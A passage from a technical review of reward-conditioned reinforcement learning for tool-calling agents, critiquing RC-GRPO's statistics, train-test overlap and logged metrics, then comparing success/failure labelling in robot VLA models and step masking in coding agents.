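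They describe plain GRPO as unconditioned. If this means its prompts contained no reward token, Qwen gained 25 points from the first stage without being prompted for a high reward. The gain would then come from what the model learned from the additional data and training. The five configurations don't include a model after its first stage alone, so the scores don't show how much reinforcement learning added to either kind of fine-tuning.

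### Chance and unequal training

With 80 test tasks, 2.5 percentage points equals two tasks. The next table gives the differences between configurations, again with one standard error, calculated by treating the two sets of results as independent.

| Change | Held fixed | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT → reward-conditioned | GRPO | +25.00 ± 7.4 | +11.25 ± 7.7 |
| SFT → reward-conditioned | RC-GRPO | +38.75 ± 6.9 | +13.75 ± 7.7 |
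| GRPO → RC-GRPO | Reward-conditioned | +11.25 ± 6.3 | +2.50 ± 7.9 |
| GRPO → RC-GRPO | SFT | −2.50 ± 7.9 | 0.00 ± 7.5 |

Only Qwen's gains from the first stage are clearly larger than chance would produce. The 11.25-point gain from adding reward tokens to Qwen's reinforcement learning is 1.8 standard errors, and LLaMA's 2.5-point gain is indistinguishable from zero.

A paired test could be more precise, because both versions of Qwen attempted the same tasks. RC-GRPO solved nine more tasks overall. An exact McNemar test uses only the tasks that one model solved and the other missed. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if plain GRPO solved no more than four tasks that RC-GRPO missed. The totals alone don't show whether it did.

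Running the same model twice can also change the result. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) found that 22 to 147 of the 800 multi-turn verdicts changed between two runs of the same open model under equivalent conditions, even at a temperature close to zero. At that rate, 2 to 15 verdicts would change on 80 tasks, although many of these changes would cancel out. The largest figure comes from a model that reasons at length before every call. *PROOF-Gen* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) found only one to three changes in 240 tasks with two small models, so Qwen2.5-7B is probably near the lower end of the range.

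Retraining adds more variation than the standard errors show. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 4 in three independent runs on the missing-function category of the same benchmark, and the peak scores were 35.1%, 35.9% and 43.9%. With only one training run per configuration, a gap of several points between configurations could easily be due to chance.

The configurations also received different amounts of training. Besides the gap between 450 and 90 updates in the first stage, the second-stage batch size is listed as 256 for RC-GRPO and 64 for the GRPO baseline. Neither number is divisible by five, the number of runs per task, so the batch size is presumably the number of tasks. An RC-GRPO update would then use 1,280 runs and a GRPO update 320, for totals of about 448,000 and 112,000 runs over the roughly 350 steps in the logs.

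Neither comparison isolates the effect of the reward tokens. The first-stage comparison also changes the number of updates and adds the failed runs, and the second-stage comparison also changes the batch size. Running SFT for 450 updates and using the same batch size for both kinds of reinforcement learning would remove the differences in update count and batch size.

### Variants of the test tasks in the training data

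The uneven test counts of 18, 23, 17 and 22 don't fit a split by task number if every number occurs once in each category, because holding out 20 numbers with all their variants would put exactly 20 test tasks in each. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) indicates that every number does occur once in each category. It describes the four categories as 200 tasks each, made by altering the same underlying scenarios, and tasks with the same number share a goal and an environment. Zhong and colleagues nonetheless give their split as the reason for the uneven counts.

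A test task has no variant in the training data only if all four variants of its scenario are in the test set. The test set has only 17 missing-function tasks, so it can contain at most 17 complete scenarios. Those would account for 68 of its 80 tasks, so at least 12 test tasks have a variant in the training data. The category counts look much more like a random draw of 80 tasks from 800, in which each category would typically differ from 20 by three or four, than a split that kept scenarios whole. In a random draw, the chance that a test task's other three variants were all drawn too is about one in a thousand, so practically every test task would have a variant in the training data.

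This matters a lot because the training successes are the benchmark's reference solutions. A model tested on a long-context task may have trained on nearly the same calls in a version of that task with fewer files. Every trained configuration had this advantage, but the conditioned first stage went through the reference solutions five times, while SFT went through them only twice. If the models partly memorised the solutions, the conditioned model's extra passes would have given it a larger advantage.

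### Where low tokens add variance

Zhong and colleagues explain the benefit of their second stage with a bound on the variance of rewards within a group. If the high and low tokens lead to average rewards that differ by at least $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_g^2] \ \ge\ \frac{G-1}{G}\, p(1-p)\, \varepsilon^2$$

With $p = 0.5$ and groups of five, the right-hand side is $0.2\,\varepsilon^2$. In the earlier file example, the agent succeeds 82% of the time after the high token and 18% after the low one, so the expected variance is at least $0.2 \times 0.64^2 = 0.082$.

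The bound is correct, but for a reward of 0 or 1 there is an exact formula that tells us more. Let $\mu_h$ and $\mu_l$ be the success rates after the high and low tokens. Because the program draws each run's token independently, every run in the group succeeds with the same overall probability

$$m = p\,\mu_h + (1-p)\,\mu_l \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\sigma_g^2] = \frac{G-1}{G}\, m(1-m)$$

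The variance depends only on the mean success rate $m$, and it is largest when $m$ is one half. Low tokens lower the mean, which helps if the model succeeds too often for its groups to contain both successes and failures, but hurts if it already fails too often. The table compares groups that use only the high token with groups that use both tokens, for five invented tasks.

| Success after high | Success after low | Mean with both | Variance, high only | Variance, both | Mixed groups, high only | Mixed groups, both |
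|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.192 | 0% | 91% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 94% | 83% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 41% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With $p = 0.5$ and a low token that lowers the success rate, using both tokens increases the variance only if $3\mu_h + \mu_l > 2$. If the low token always leads to failure, this requires the model to succeed more than two thirds of the time after the high token. Adding the low token can't produce a success on a task that the model never solves.

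The best share of high tokens, $p$, also differs by task. On the first task in the table, a $p$ of 0.375 brings the mean to one half. On any task with a high-token success rate below one half, it is best to use only high tokens. A program could estimate the best $p$ from recent runs and adjust it during training. The fixed value of 0.5 maximises $p(1-p)$ in the bound, but not the variance itself.

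This may be why Qwen seems to gain more than LLaMA from the second stage. After the conditioned first stage and plain GRPO, Qwen solved 74% of the test tasks and LLaMA 46%, so LLaMA probably had more training tasks on which low tokens were useless or harmful. Still, the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

### More variance is not always more to learn from

Even where low tokens do increase the variance, part of the increase carries no information about how to act. The variance of the reward splits into three terms:

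$$\text{Var}(R) = \underbrace{p(1-p)(\mu_h-\mu_l)^2}_{\text{between tokens}} + \underbrace{p\,\mu_h(1-\mu_h)}_{\text{after the high token}} + \underbrace{(1-p)\,\mu_l(1-\mu_l)}_{\text{after the low token}}$$

On the first task in the table, these are 0.16, 0 and 0.08. The bound guarantees the first term, which reflects the token the program happened to draw and not anything the agent did.

Every high-token run on this task succeeds, so all of them get positive advantages in a mixed group. But these advantages don't favour one high-token run over another, and their effect cancels out when averaged over many runs. Only the low-token runs differ in outcome, so training can directly improve only the model's behaviour after the low token. Developers use the high token at test time, so any benefit has to come through the parameters that both tokens share. For example, learning to use mv after the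 low token may strengthen the same choice after the high one. This indirect route is quite different from the account in which more variance simply means a better signal.

*Stratified GRPO* (2025) examines a similar problem in search agents, whose runs can differ in structure. When runs from different classes share one baseline, each advantage includes an offset that reflects the average reward of its class. The paper proposes normalising rewards within each class instead. In RC-GRPO, this would mean comparing high-token runs only with each other. That would remove the offset, but also the variance that the bound guarantees, and the first task in the table would again contribute nothing to the high-token policy.

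Chen and colleagues found a case on BFCL where mixed rewards were clearly misleading. In a missing-function task, the user asks for something that requires a tool the agent doesn't yet have, and the tool becomes available on the next turn. In one group of runs, Gemma 4 correctly called no tool on the first of these turns every time. The rewards were still a mix of 0 and 1 (standard deviation 0.477) because some runs went wrong later. Training that first response on these rewards would treat the same decision as good in some runs and bad in others.

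To measure this, Chen and colleagues sampled eight possible actions at a fixed point in a run and continued from each action four times. If $Q(x,a)$ is the average score after action $a$ in situation $x$, the variance of the score $z$ separates into

$$\text{Var}(z \mid x) = \text{Var}_a\, Q(x,a) + \mathbb{E}_a\, \text{Var}(z \mid x, a)$$

The first part depends on the action, and the second is noise from what happens afterwards. Chen and colleagues then trained one version of Gemma on the turn before the missing item arrived and another on the turn after, and tested each on 200 tasks.

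| Category | Turn trained | Variance due to the action | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing function | After the tool arrives | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Missing function | Before the tool arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
| Missing parameter | Before the value arrives | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Missing parameter | After the value arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

In both categories, the turn with the larger action-dependent variance improved more, although the missing-parameter gain is small. The same nested sampling could test Zhong and colleagues' explanation directly. Sampling several actions after the high-reward token, and continuing each several times, would show whether there was anything left to learn with that token in the prompt.

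Varying the prompt within a group may work better when the variations suggest different ways to succeed. Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) tried this on mathematics problems in *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*. In each group of eight runs, five had an added instruction, such as to look for a symmetry, and three had none. They also trained the model to reproduce the correct runs without the instruction, and tested it without added instructions.

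The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 5.0% higher than with DAPO, and the improvement held across five training seeds. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no improvement over DAPO. Before training, the instructions hadn't widened the range of problems this larger model could solve in 256 attempts.

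Dilkes and colleagues recommend this comparison as a low-effort test of whether the method can help. For reward tokens, developers could check before reinforcement learning begins whether a model ever solves a task when given the low token but fails it when given the high one. DAPO's filter would also be a useful baseline because it handles uniform groups without tokens, but none of the five configurations includes it.

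### The advantage spread

Zhong and colleagues support their explanation with measurements from the last 70 steps of Qwen's training. Their main statistic is the advantage spread, which they define as the gap between the largest and smallest advantage within a group. They also logged the gradient norm (the size of the proposed update) and the entropy (how random the model's choices are). The entropy column compares the first 70 steps with the last 70.

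| First stage | Second stage | Spread | Gradient norm | Entropy, early → late | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-conditioned | RC-GRPO | 3.58 | 2.7 | 0.079 → 0.037 | 85.00% |
| Reward-conditioned | GRPO | 3.46 | 2.5 | 0.029 → 0.066 | 73.75% |
| SFT | GRPO | 3.22 | 6.5 | 0.037 → 0.216 | 48.75% |
| SFT | RC-GRPO | 3.51 | 14.2 | 0.104 → 0.317 | 46.25% |

These spreads are impossible for a group of five. With rewards of 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 2.5. Even with partial rewards, the gap between the largest and smallest of $G$ normalised values can't exceed $\sqrt{2G}$, which is 3.16 for a group of five, and all four reported spreads are larger than that.

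The figures do fit a gap taken across a whole batch. The largest advantage in a batch comes from a group with one success, and the smallest from a group with one failure. The gap between them is 4.00 if the standard deviation divides by $G$, as in Zhong and colleagues' proofs. Many programs divide by $G-1$ instead, which gives extremes of 1.789 and −1.789 and a gap of 3.578, or 3.58 rounded, as reported.

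If this reading is right, 3.58 is the maximum spread, and a run's average reaches it only if nearly every batch contains both a group with exactly one success and a group with exactly one failure. Larger batches are more likely to contain both. Suppose 2% of groups have exactly one success and every batch has a group with exactly one failure. A batch of 64 tasks then contains both kinds 73% of the time, and a batch of 256 does so 99% of the time. If the remaining batches instead have a group with two successes, the average spread is 3.39 for the smaller batch size and 3.57 for the larger one, with the same model and tokens. The two RC-GRPO runs, which presumably used the larger batch size, do have the two highest spreads.

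Another possible explanation is normalisation over all the steps in a group instead of over its runs, as in a GRPO implementation described in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026). Short successful runs among long failed ones could then produce a gap above 3.16. But the gap would depend on the lengths of the runs, and an average of exactly 3.58 would be a coincidence.

The spread is a poor measure of diversity even when a program computes it within each group. In a group with mixed 0-or-1 rewards, the spread equals one divided by the rewards' standard deviation, so it is larger for lopsided groups (2.50) than for balanced ones (2.04). *Coverage, Not Targeting* reports a more direct measure, the proportion of groups with mixed rewards. The spread doesn't follow the test scores either, as the configuration with the second-highest spread has the lowest score of the four.

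The other logs also show no sign that the baseline's updates vanished. In the last 70 steps, the gradient norm was 6.5 for SFT followed by GRPO, more than twice the 2.7 for the best configuration. SFT followed by GRPO also started with slightly higher entropy than the conditioned model followed by GRPO (0.037 against 0.029) but ended 25 points behind. If an overconfident first-stage model were the main obstacle, the model that started with lower entropy should have ended behind.

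Zhong and colleagues argue from the entropy logs that RC-GRPO doesn't work by making the model more random, and the falling entropy under RC-GRPO supports them. In the first 70 steps, however, the tokens raised entropy by a factor of 2.7 after conditioned fine-tuning and 2.8 after SFT. The SFT model had never seen the tokens, so this early increase could be a reaction to an unfamiliar prompt and isn't evidence that the model had learned two ways of behaving.

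Instability may explain the weak SFT results better than vanishing updates. The entropy of the model trained with SFT and GRPO rose almost sixfold. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes sudden collapses in tool-use training. The probabilities of certain control tokens jump, and the model stops writing properly structured calls but keeps its underlying ability. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning made training much more stable, but the models did worse on unfamiliar formats and content. Zhong and colleagues' logs show no such collapse, but counting badly formatted calls in the SFT runs would be a simple way to check.

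### Commercial models and other BFCL scores

Zhong and colleagues also ran five models through their developers' APIs on the 80 test tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 61.25%, GLM-4.7 58.75%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 57.50%, Gemini 3 Pro 53.75% and GPT-5.2 50.00%. The comparison dates from early 2026, and the newest model with a date in its name is from December 2025, so it doesn't show how Qwen would compare with later models.

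Qwen's lead of almost 24 points over Opus, with a standard error of 6.8, is too large to be chance. But Qwen had trained on 720 tasks from the same benchmark, with reference solutions, and these almost certainly included variants of the test tasks. The result shows that specialised training can help a small model beat Opus on a familiar set of tasks, but it doesn't show that Qwen is the better agent in general.

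The tasks may also have been easier than in the standard version of the benchmark by Patil and colleagues, where each user request arrives in its own turn. In a missing-parameter task, the user leaves out a value that the agent needs and supplies it a turn later, so the agent has to wait for it rather than guess. For reinforcement learning, Zhong and colleagues merged all the requests into one message with numbered steps, and the test tasks apparently have the same format. If so, the missing value would appear further down in the same message, and the agent wouldn't have to wait for it.

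The scores by category fit this suspicion. Together, the five models solved 50% of the ordinary tasks, 51% of those with a missing parameter, 59% with a missing function and 64% with a long context. Two rows of the published results, including the one for Opus, list some percentages under the wrong category, but the number of tasks in each category shows where they belong. The samples are small, but complications that should make tasks harder seem to have had no effect.

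A missing function or parameter has a large effect on scores in the standard format. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Function Calling on BFCL Multi-turn V4*, which collects published scores, listed Qwen3-235B at 58.5% on ordinary tasks, 54% with a long context, 47.5% with a missing function and 35% with a missing parameter. The model averages 48.75%, although it is more than thirty times the size of Qwen2.5-7B. AgenticQwen-30B-A3B, a smaller model specialised for agent work, averages 49.1% but scores only 29% on tasks with a missing parameter.

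Scoring is also stricter in the standard version. According to *Asking Earns Nothing*, a task passes only if every turn passes, so an agent that finishes work one turn earlier than the script expects can fail even though the user got what they asked for. Zhong and colleagues check the whole run once, at the end. Ta and colleagues fine-tuned two models of about 4 billion parameters on 385 successful runs and tested them on 240 tasks under the turn-by-turn rules. Gemma 4 rose from 12.5% to 19.7% and Qwen3-4B from 23.6% to 25.5%. They didn't use reinforcement learning, so the gap to 85% has several causes, but the two sets of scores are clearly not on the same scale.

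No independent group appears to have published a replication of RC-GRPO as of December 2026. A good replication would put all four variants of a task in either the training set or the test set, and train each configuration for the same number of updates with the same batch size. It could also hold out a different tenth of the task numbers in each of ten training runs. Each of the 800 tasks would then be tested once, which would reduce the standard error of a score near 50% from 5.6 points to about 1.8.

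## Robot policies trained with success and failure labels

Several teams have also applied reward-conditioned fine-tuning to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control many recent robots. VLA models are language models extended to take camera images as input and output motor commands. Here, the actions are arm movements instead of tool calls.

The results conflict. Labelling whole runs made two robot models worse, while two systems that label short stretches of a run report large gains.

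### Labels for whole runs

The test closest to this report's method is in *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks with hidden traps. In one task, the robot has to put a cube into a box covered by an almost invisible lid. The training runs came from general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, that controlled a robot arm through tool calls. The simulator recorded the arm's movements 20 times per second.

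Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two VLA models, Physical Intelligence's $\pi_{0.5}$ (the π is part of the name and doesn't stand for a policy) and DM0.5-MEM, to produce these movements directly. DM0.5-MEM also receives earlier camera images from the same attempt. They used 31 tasks, with two scene layouts of each for training and a third for testing. They trained one version of each model on 511 successful runs, and another on successful and failed runs with "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" added to the instruction. The amount of training was matched. At test time the instruction always ended with "Outcome: success". The table gives the number of tasks solved.

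| Model and training | Held-out layouts (31), first attempt | Held-out layouts, within three attempts | Training layouts (62), first attempt | Training layouts, within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 30,000 steps, successes only | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 30,000 steps, labelled failures added | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 50,000 steps, successes only | 2 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
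| $\pi_{0.5}$, 50,000 steps, labelled failures added | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| DM0.5-MEM, successes only | 5 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| DM0.5-MEM, labelled failures added | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Every three-attempt score fell. The held-out scores fell from 7 to 2 and from 6 to 1, and neither drop is conclusive alone. Even if the labelled model solved no task that the other missed, an exact McNemar test on a net loss of five tasks would give a p-value of 0.06. But two different models declined in the same way, and both also declined on the layouts they had trained on, so the problem is not just poor generalisation to new scenes.

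Xie and colleagues caution that with a fixed amount of training, failed runs displace successful ones, and that their results don't isolate the cause of the decline. The displacement may have been severe, because in the released data for these kinds of task, failures outnumber successes 1,904 to 906 and seem to be about twice as long. If the training mix was similar, successes made up only a sixth to a third of the labelled models' training data, and a fairer control for the 50,000-step model would be a success-only model stopped between 8,000 and 17,000 steps. The scores on training layouts also suggest that the labelled models were trained too little on successes. Between 30,000 and 50,000 steps, the labelled $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 5 to 10, while the success-only version had stopped improving.

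Another possible cause is that the runs came from different agents. GPT-6 Astra solved 50% of the benchmark's tasks on the first attempt and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 7.5%, so the success label partly indicates that a stronger agent produced the run. Successful runs can also contain mistakes. In 87% of GPT-6 Astra's first-attempt successes, the agent made an error and fixed it before the attempt ended, and a model trained on such a run learns the error under "Outcome: success".

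### Nine sound steps and one wrong one

Suppose a robot carries out nine steps of a task well and drops the cube on the tenth. An outcome label marks all ten steps as failure. Labeling each step by its advantage over the policy's average from the same state instead gives only the tenth step a bad label.

Suppose the robot gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently, and succeeds only if all ten are right. Of 1,000 runs, 349 succeed, and the 10,000 steps divide as follows.

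| Label | Good label, sound steps | Good label, wrong steps | Bad label, sound steps | Bad label, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the whole run | 3,487 | 0 | 5,513 | 1,000 |
| Each step, judged perfectly | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

With either outcome labels or step labels, the good label covers only sound steps, so with unlimited data both would produce the same policy at test time. With limited data, step labels give the model 2.6 times as many good examples. Step labels are also more useful for predicting actions. Without labels, the lowest possible loss for choosing between the sound and the wrong action is 0.325 per step. Outcome labels lower it only to 0.279, because 85% of the steps in failed runs are sound, while perfect step labels lower it to zero. Step labels therefore reduce the loss about seven times as much as outcome labels do, so the model is less likely to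 ignore them.

Real failures often resemble this example. *STEAM* (2026), which estimates advantages from robot recordings, reports that failures in a towel task and a chip-checkout task usually came in the middle or late stages, after the robot had accumulated positive advantages. Failures in a cola task came at the first grasp, before the robot had done anything worth learning from.

The wrong step can also be hard to find. *π\*0.6* (2025), Physical Intelligence's announcement of a newer model, describes a robot that picks up the filter holder of an espresso machine at a bad angle and later struggles to insert it. Step labels are useful only if the method that assigns them can trace such a failure back to its cause, in this case the grasp.

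### RECAP: a value function assigns the labels

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, use a second model for this, called a value function. Their method, RECAP, trains it on recorded runs to predict how many steps remain until success, as a negative number, with a very low value for runs that fail. The reward is −1 for every step before the end. The advantage at step $t$ is then

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

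where $r$ is the reward, $o_t$ is what the robot observes, $V$ is the predicted value and $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps now and 340 a second later. The robot has made 60 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage is −50 − 340 + 400 = 10. If it fumbles and the prediction rises to 420, the advantage is −70.

Actions above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest get "Advantage: negative". In fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions count as positive, which gives many sound but ordinary actions the negative label. They leave out the label 30% of the time and always mark human corrections as positive. After each round of collection, they retrain from the original pretrained model on all the data for the task.

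The resulting model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, completed more than twice as many tasks per hour in espresso making and varied laundry folding as a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations, and its failure rate was about half as high. Much of this improvement could come from the new runs and human corrections, which the demonstration-only version never saw. On a simpler laundry task without human corrections, the model folded 50% more items per hour after two rounds of training, with 300 autonomous runs per round.

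For comparison, Amin and colleagues also trained a policy on their final laundry data with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions strongly and bad ones weakly or not at all. This policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly than $\pi^*_{0.6}$. The result is evidence for labelling over filtering, though the weighted version started from a model pretrained without advantage labels. They report no version trained with outcome labels and none trained on the same runs without labels.

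### CLIFT: comparing actions from similar states

In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) worked with Gemini Robotics On-Device, a Google DeepMind model that outsiders can change only by submitting examples to a fine-tuning service. They couldn't alter the loss or the architecture, so they had to add the feedback to the data as a label.

They divided each run into chunks of 1.6 seconds. A reward model, calibrated on 100 human comparisons between runs, scored the quality of the movement in each frame. For every chunk, the program searched the other runs for chunks that began in a visually similar state. A chunk got the positive label if its score over the next 1.8 seconds was in the top 30% of this group. A failed run could therefore contain positive chunks, and a successful run could contain negative ones.

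A humanoid robot first learned from two hours of demonstrations per task. It then went through two rounds of practice, each with 100 runs that were labelled as successes or failures and used for retraining. Its success rate rose from 93% to 100% at packing a box, from 70% to 98% at inserting a bottle into a carrier, and from 53% to 96% at passing a plate between hands. The robot practised and was tested on the same few starting arrangements, five for the plate, so these scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in new scenes.

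Chen, Srikanth and colleagues also tried training without labels on only the 30% of runs with the highest total reward. This worked about as well as chunk labels on the two easier tasks. On the plate task it reached about 84% success, a gain of 31 points compared with 43 for chunk labels. The researchers attribute the 12-point difference to learning from failures, reasoning that most runs on hard tasks fail. But the robot already succeeded in 53% of its plate runs before the first round, so keeping only 30 of every 100 would have discarded at least 23 successes, which could explain part of the gap.

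### Both kinds of label in the same experiment

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, compared the two kinds of label directly. Their simulated arm moves a chess king between named squares. In one experiment, they added 1,000 runs from a $\pi_{0.5}$ policy with a 32% success rate to 1,000 demonstrations. They labelled the frames either by the run's outcome or with a value function, as in RECAP. A second experiment used 10,000 runs from a policy that succeeded 60% of the time.

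No version clearly beat training on the demonstrations alone when all models had the same number of updates and 1,000 test trials each. The outcome labels didn't measurably hurt performance, but the value-based labels didn't measurably improve it either. Kripner and Straka collected new runs only once and left out RECAP's pretraining with advantage labels. They did try corrections from an automatic coach, which brought no consistent gain.

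In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that labeling which moments within a run showed progress did help. They trained robots on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 that included mistakes and retries. All 200 runs ended in success, so an outcome label would have been the same for every run. Without labels, the robot hung up a key in 1 of 30 trials. With progress labels in the prompt, it succeeded in 6 to 12, depending on how the program assigned the labels. In a bowl-stacking task, the score was 15 without labels and 15 to 21 with them. The samples are small, but the training runs were the same with and without labels, so extra data can't explain the improvement.

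### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Label applies to | Source of the failed runs | Rounds of new runs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Whole run | Other agents | None | Fewer tasks solved |
| Kripner and Straka | Whole run or single frame | The policy itself | One | No measurable change |
| Amin and colleagues | Single action | The policy itself | One or two | Large gain |
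| Chen, Srikanth and colleagues | Chunk of 1.6 seconds | The policy itself | Two | Large gain |

The chess result makes it unlikely that outcome labels alone caused the decline in *LEAF*. Kripner and Straka also matched the training budget, and their policies did no worse. But their failed runs came from the policy itself and made up about a third of the runs in the smaller experiment, so they displaced far fewer successes than in *LEAF*. The decline is more likely due to the large number of failed runs in *LEAF* and the fact that they came from other agents.

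The amount of training also matters for the positive results. In *CLIFT*, every version trained for ten passes over its data, so the version with labels on all chunks probably received more updates than the one that kept 30% of the runs.

Repeated data collection may explain much of the gap between the chess experiment and *CLIFT*, because a relative label needs several rounds to take full effect. If only 10 of 100 attempts from a state go well, the top 30% that get the positive label include those 10 and 20 bad attempts, so a policy that imitates the positive examples acts well a third of the time. If that policy makes another 100 attempts and the program ranks all 200 together, about 43 are good and 60 get the positive label. The next policy then acts well 72% of the time. In new rounds, the robot also encounters the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Even without any labels, selecting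 good runs raised the plate score by 31 points.

### What does not carry over to text agents

Robot labels depend on progress that a camera can see. A short-horizon reward model, like the one in *CLIFT*, would probably give the moving and copying runs of the file task the same rating. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the experts who judged text agents' steps likewise gave less useful feedback without access to the reference solution.

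Comparable states are also rarer among long histories of tool calls than among a robot's camera views. The histories change how much a label adds, because a text agent can read its own earlier mistakes and may infer more about the state of the run from them than from the label. The $\pi_{0.5}$ policy in *LEAF*, by contrast, sees only the current images.

RECAP rewards speed, and part of its improvement is that robots finish the same task sooner. A pass-or-fail checker does not measure the equivalent gain in a tool-using agent, because an agent that completes a task with half as many calls gets the same score as before.

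An advantage of software over hardware is that a developer can save the state of a simulated file system and restart from it as often as needed. The developer could then use the nested sampling that Chen, Zhao and colleagues used on Gemma 4 to test directly whether mv or cp leads to success, without a value function or a search for similar states. After that, the developer could label the single wrong call, or keep it in the context without training the model to reproduce it.

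## Masking, contrasting or repairing failed runs instead

Instead of using reward tokens, a developer can mask the loss on a faulty step, which keeps the step in the context without training the model to reproduce it. A developer can also train the model to prefer a successful run to a failed one, or use the failed run to obtain a new success. Each of these methods requires something beyond a final score, and the extra resources needed vary widely.

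### Masking the faulty steps

Masking gives each step a weight $w_t$ in the usual loss, normally 1 for a sound step and 0 for a faulty one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau} \sum_{t} w_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Suppose an agent finds the report, calls cp by mistake, notices the second copy and deletes the original. If masking gives the cp call a loss weight of 0, the model still learns the search and the correction. Reward-conditioned fine-tuning would also train the model on the cp call if the run failed, and labeling the run with the low-reward token only partly prevents the model from making such mistakes when given the high-reward token. Masking also needs no reward token at test time.

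The hard part is finding the faulty steps, and error messages are the cheapest guide. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, trained coding agents on runs by a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Their program searches the tool output for error messages by pattern matching and masks the response that caused each one. It spares errors that come from reproducing a bug or running tests, which are a normal part of the work. (The paper's introduction, however, lists failing tests among the errors it masks.)

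On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked software issues, masking raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 40.2% to 42.2% and a 32-billion-parameter model from 50.4% to 52.6%. Both had learned from easier runs before harder ones. Without that ordering, masking added 2.4 and 3.0 points. Each gain is only 10 to 15 issues, but masking helped in all four comparisons. These comparisons mostly concern mistakes inside successful runs, because 14,100 of the 18,100 training runs had passed every test. The other 4,000 had found the right file but failed to fix it. Adding them raised the smaller model's score from 41.0% to 42.2%.

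*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on an open agent model named ROME, describes a similar mask based on runtime logs. A turn gets a weight of 0 if its tool call ends in an error, such as a timeout or a syntax error, or if it is irrelevant to the current subtask. The loss for each run is then divided by the number of remaining tokens, so a sound step counts for more in a mostly faulty run than in a clean one. ROME solved 57.4% of SWE-bench Verified, but its training also included about 800 billion tokens of further pretraining and a stage of reinforcement learning, so the score can't be credited to masking.

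Neither program would catch the copying run, because cp works without an error, so catching it takes a judge that understands the task. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a team at JetBrains had Claude 4 Sonnet label every step of each coding run as good, unnecessary or harmful. Claude read each whole run in one call, without being told whether it had succeeded, and labeling 5,000 runs cost $660. The team masked the harmful steps, about 7% of all steps in the failed runs, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The table gives the fine-tuned model's average score on SWE-bench Verified.

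| Training runs | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures, masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 masked failures | 32.2% |

Failed runs alone took the model most of the way from 7.0% to 30.9%, presumably because they come from a stronger model and show how to use the tools. (The JetBrains blog post on *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* gives 27.7% for unmasked failures, which is the lowest of three training runs. The table has their average.)

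Adding masked failures to the successes raised the score by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The interval probably understates the uncertainty, because retraining with a different random seed changes the score by 1.1 points on average and the team apparently trained each model in this comparison only once. Masking added 3.7 points when failures were half the data but only 1.2 when they were all of it, even though it then covered twice the share of the steps, so some of the 3.7 points is likely to be luck.

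### How accurate the judge has to be

The JetBrains team checked Claude's judgments against human labels for 444 steps. Claude found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. In the file task, a judge like this would leave most of the harmful steps in place. The table ignores false alarms and shows how often a model would choose mv after training without reward tokens on different parts of the 100 runs described earlier.

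| Training data | mv calls | cp calls | Share of mv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| All runs, unmasked | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| All runs, judge finds 28% of the wrong calls | 50 | 37 | 57% |
| All runs, judge finds every wrong call in failed runs | 50 | 5 | 91% |

With the weak judge, the agent is much worse at the decisive choice than it would be if the developer had discarded the failed runs. Any net benefit has to come from routine steps, where the failed runs are useful anyway. A developer could combine the methods by masking the flagged steps and putting the low-reward token on the failed runs, so that the bad calls the judge missed do less harm.

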